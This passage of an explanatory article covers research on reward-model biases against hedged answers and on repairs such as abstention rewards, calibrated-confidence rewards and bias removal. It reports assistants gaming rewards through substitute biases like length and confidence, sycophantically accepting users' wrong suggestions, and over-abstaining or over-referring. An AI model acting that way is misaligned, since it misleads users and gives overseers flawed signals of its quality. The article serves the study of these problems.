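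The edit also did little visible damage, as average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after. The test's questions and wording vary, and the edit changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the old ones. The direction therefore captured more than a single stock phrase, although the main results still depend on the phrase that Fein and colleagues used to find it.

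The strength of the correction matters. In a related test, the researchers removed the directions associated with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels. At full strength, this raised the correlation between one model's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed close to 0.35. That model's preference for confident labels evidently contained useful information about which answers were right, which was lost when the directions were fully removed.

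Some biases could not be corrected this way at all. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreement with the user, the rate at which the larger Qwen model accepted a user's wrong suggestion on reasoning questions fell from 37% to 16%. But the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong by itself also fell, from 57% to 17%. The model represents agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong too similarly for this method to separate them. The researchers also expect a simple correction to fail for reward models' preference for the writing style of particular language models, because style is closely tied to content.

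This suggests the method could help only some dull answers. The researchers could compare answers with and without a hedge because adding one doesn't change the advice. But advice to wait and a five-step regimen tell the reader to do different things, so a direction computed from such pairs would mix dullness with medical content. Removing it might make the reward model worse at distinguishing good treatment from bad. Referrals have the same problem. Comparing flat and energetic versions of "rest and wait" would keep the advice the same, but it would correct only for tone.

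### Giving "I don't know" its own score

Where a program can check the answer, a developer can replace the reward model with a rule that doesn't favour guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* proposes such a rule, called Reinforced Hesitation. The model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for an error.

If the model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth on average

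p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining is worth 0, so the model should answer only when p − λ(1 − p) is positive. Rearranging gives the same threshold that Kalai and colleagues used to test for overconfidence:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. The model should then answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right if λ is 1, or more than 90% if λ is 9. If it has a 70% chance of giving the correct date of a battle, answering is worth an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points when λ is 1 and 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points when λ is 9, so "I don't know" is the better reply when λ is 9. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual scoring rule, which favours guessing.

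The researchers first trained a small model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With moderate penalties, errors fell to a few per cent or less, and the model abstained on most of the hard puzzles but on only 5% to 10% of the easy ones. At a penalty of 20, however, it said "I don't know" to every puzzle, which avoided errors but made it useless.

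A penalty of 10 nearly had the same effect. The model trained with this penalty abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%. A developer who stopped training too early would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

They then trained a larger model on difficult competition mathematics:

| Penalty for an error (λ) | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
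|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | about 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 34% | 3% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered the share of correct answers by only one percentage point and the share of errors by about five. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowered correct answers by about 25 points and errors by another 3.5, a loss of about seven correct answers for every error avoided. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but would be maddening in homework help. The same trade-off appeared on medical exam questions.

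One model that adjusts to the stakes would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. The researchers tried this by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

An abstention can also be useful as a signal to try another model. The researchers gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first, and whenever a model abstained, they passed the problem to one less likely to abstain. This chain got 90% of problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts, while taking the majority of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty got 91%.

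### Stated confidence and separate checkers

TruthRL, another project, also gives different rewards to correct answers, abstentions and errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruthRL uses a language model to judge whether an answer is correct. The judge can score answers that an exact-match program would miss, but its biases can enter the reward.

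*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, rewards accurate confidence instead of abstention. The model gives its best answer and states a probability, q, that it is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that result. If the true chance of being right is p, the average deduction is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. Suppose an assistant guesses that a cold will end on Saturday and has a 15% chance of being right. Claiming 90% confidence costs it 0.69 points on average, and admitting to 15% costs 0.13. The model still gives its best guess, and the reader decides whether 15% is good enough. People in the studies of human advisers accepted numerical probabilities, so this kind of honesty may also annoy raters less than "I'm not sure".

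*Honesty over Accuracy* compared its method, Reinforced Hesitation, with one like this on mathematics, letting the second model answer only when its stated confidence was high enough. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty. Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large.

A more recent comparison by Terven and colleagues is less favourable to retraining the assistant. They tested Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on short factual questions, with error penalties that made answering worthwhile only above a 65% or an 85% chance of being right. One approach used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate checker, which estimated whether each answer was correct and replaced doubtful ones with "I don't know".

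On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the trained checker let the model answer more questions with a lower error rate than the baseline did. The baseline filtered answers using the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, adjusted to match its real accuracy. With the baseline, the model answered 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the checker, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

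Terven and colleagues tested three refinements to reinforcement learning, such as making the penalty in the reward match the one stated in the prompt. Each looked helpful on average, but results varied so much between training runs that the gains could have been chance. In earlier experiments with three models, penalizing errors had clearly beaten a reward that scored mistakes and abstentions alike. Penalizing errors therefore has support, but how to improve on it remains uncertain. Their training used only 504 questions per run, compared with 80,000 logic puzzles in the other project, which may explain some of the difference.

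They also identify an obstacle to any attempt to teach dull answers this way. During training, the model writes several replies to a question, and the method rewards each reply for how much better it does than the others. If every reply attempts an answer, the penalty for answering is the same for all of them and cancels out. The model has to say "I don't know" sometimes to learn that this reply is worth more.

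Neither approach succeeded on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. The checker, trained only on TriviaQA, approved answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. At these penalties, the system would have scored better by never answering. A checker that works on trivia may not work on other kinds of questions.

### Advice that no program can check

All these rewards depend on judging whether an answer is correct, which is difficult even for trivia. A person reviewed 150 responses from Terven and colleagues' experiment, using labels proposed by ChatGPT, and found that 40 responses the grading program had marked wrong were right. The sample deliberately included different kinds of cases, so it doesn't give the program's overall error rate. But an assistant trained on such marks may learn to abstain on questions it has answered correctly.

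Advice such as "rest and wait" is harder still to score, since no program can check it. A developer might count "see a doctor" as abstention and give it 0 points, with 1 for the right home treatment and −λ for the wrong one. That would work for a three-day cold. But for someone on the fourth day of a high temperature, the referral is the correct answer and should get the full point, so whoever scores the answers needs medical judgement to tell the two cases apart.

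The difference between "I don't know" and "nobody can know" raises a similar problem. If an assistant can't name the capital of Palau, it lacks a fact that others have, and 0 points is fair. If it says that nobody can name the day a cold will end, it is right and should earn 1 point. A program that counts both answers as abstentions would give the second answer 0 points too. With λ at 1, a guess at the day would even earn more on average if it had a better than even chance of being right. These rewards are therefore best suited to one kind of dull answer, an admission that the assistant doesn't know something checkable.

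### When a repair moves the problem elsewhere

The main objection to correcting one bias at a time is that the assistant may learn to exploit another instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls this bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user tend to occur together, and each is partly a sign of quality. If a developer stops rewarding one of them, the assistant can still increase its reward through the others.

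They demonstrated this by penalizing length. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using one of the Skywork reward models, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated the training four times at each setting. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
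| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have considered the repair a success. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty is the likely cause.

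The highest penalty was large. It took about 16 points from a 204-token answer, while the same reward model separated good from bad answers by an average of about 20 points on RewardBench 2. A smaller penalty might do less harm. Not every bias appeared to grow, since the experiment detected no increase in the model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken objection.

The experiment measured stated confidence, which rose by only 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues did not report how often the model hedged in ordinary answers. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges take up words, and that reward models then score the shorter answer as more confident. This is a reasonable guess, since a hedge at the front of an answer is easy to cut and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers without one. But the model could have become more confident without dropping any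 hedges, and the loss of 15 percentage points in accuracy needs a separate explanation. Counting hedges in the answers before and after training would test the idea directly.

If the guess is right, the usual correction for length could increase the penalty for hedged answers, even though it helps short ones such as "rest and wait".

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a repair has succeeded, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because training changes which answers the assistant writes. In their proof, they keep the reward model, the repair and the test the same and vary only the starting assistant. The test gives the same result for all four assistants, but the repair succeeds with the first, succeeds while strengthening another bias with the second, only moves the problem with the third, and overcorrects with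 the fourth.

A review of 30 published methods for correcting bias found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. The same team examined an earlier method for correcting length bias. Over a whole collection of answers, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But an assistant's training compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the correction made all four of the newer reward models favour shorter answers. In three of them, the new bias was stronger than the old one.

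The objection applies to most of the repairs above. Movva et al. and Bharadwaj et al. tested their reward models on fixed answers and did not use the models to train an assistant. Fein et al. also had their reward models, edited to correct for length, pick the best of 64 answers to each question, and the chosen answers improved with four of the five models. They did not do this for hedging. The experiments on abstention did train assistants and measure their new answers, but only on questions with a definite answer.

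Removing the penalty for hedges could also have side effects. After Fein and colleagues' edit, the four newer reward models preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one about 63% of the time. That is the right preference, but an assistant might exploit it by hedging whenever it is unsure, even when it could have worked out the answer. It might also learn to write longer answers, since hedges add words.

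Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two starting assistants, either by training them with it or by having it pick the best of many answers. The developer should then measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. To cover dull answers, the test should also mix questions where a referral, a clarifying question or advice to wait is known to be right with similar questions where it is wrong. The results would then show whether an assistant had started overusing these answers, for example by sending everyone with a cold to the doctor.
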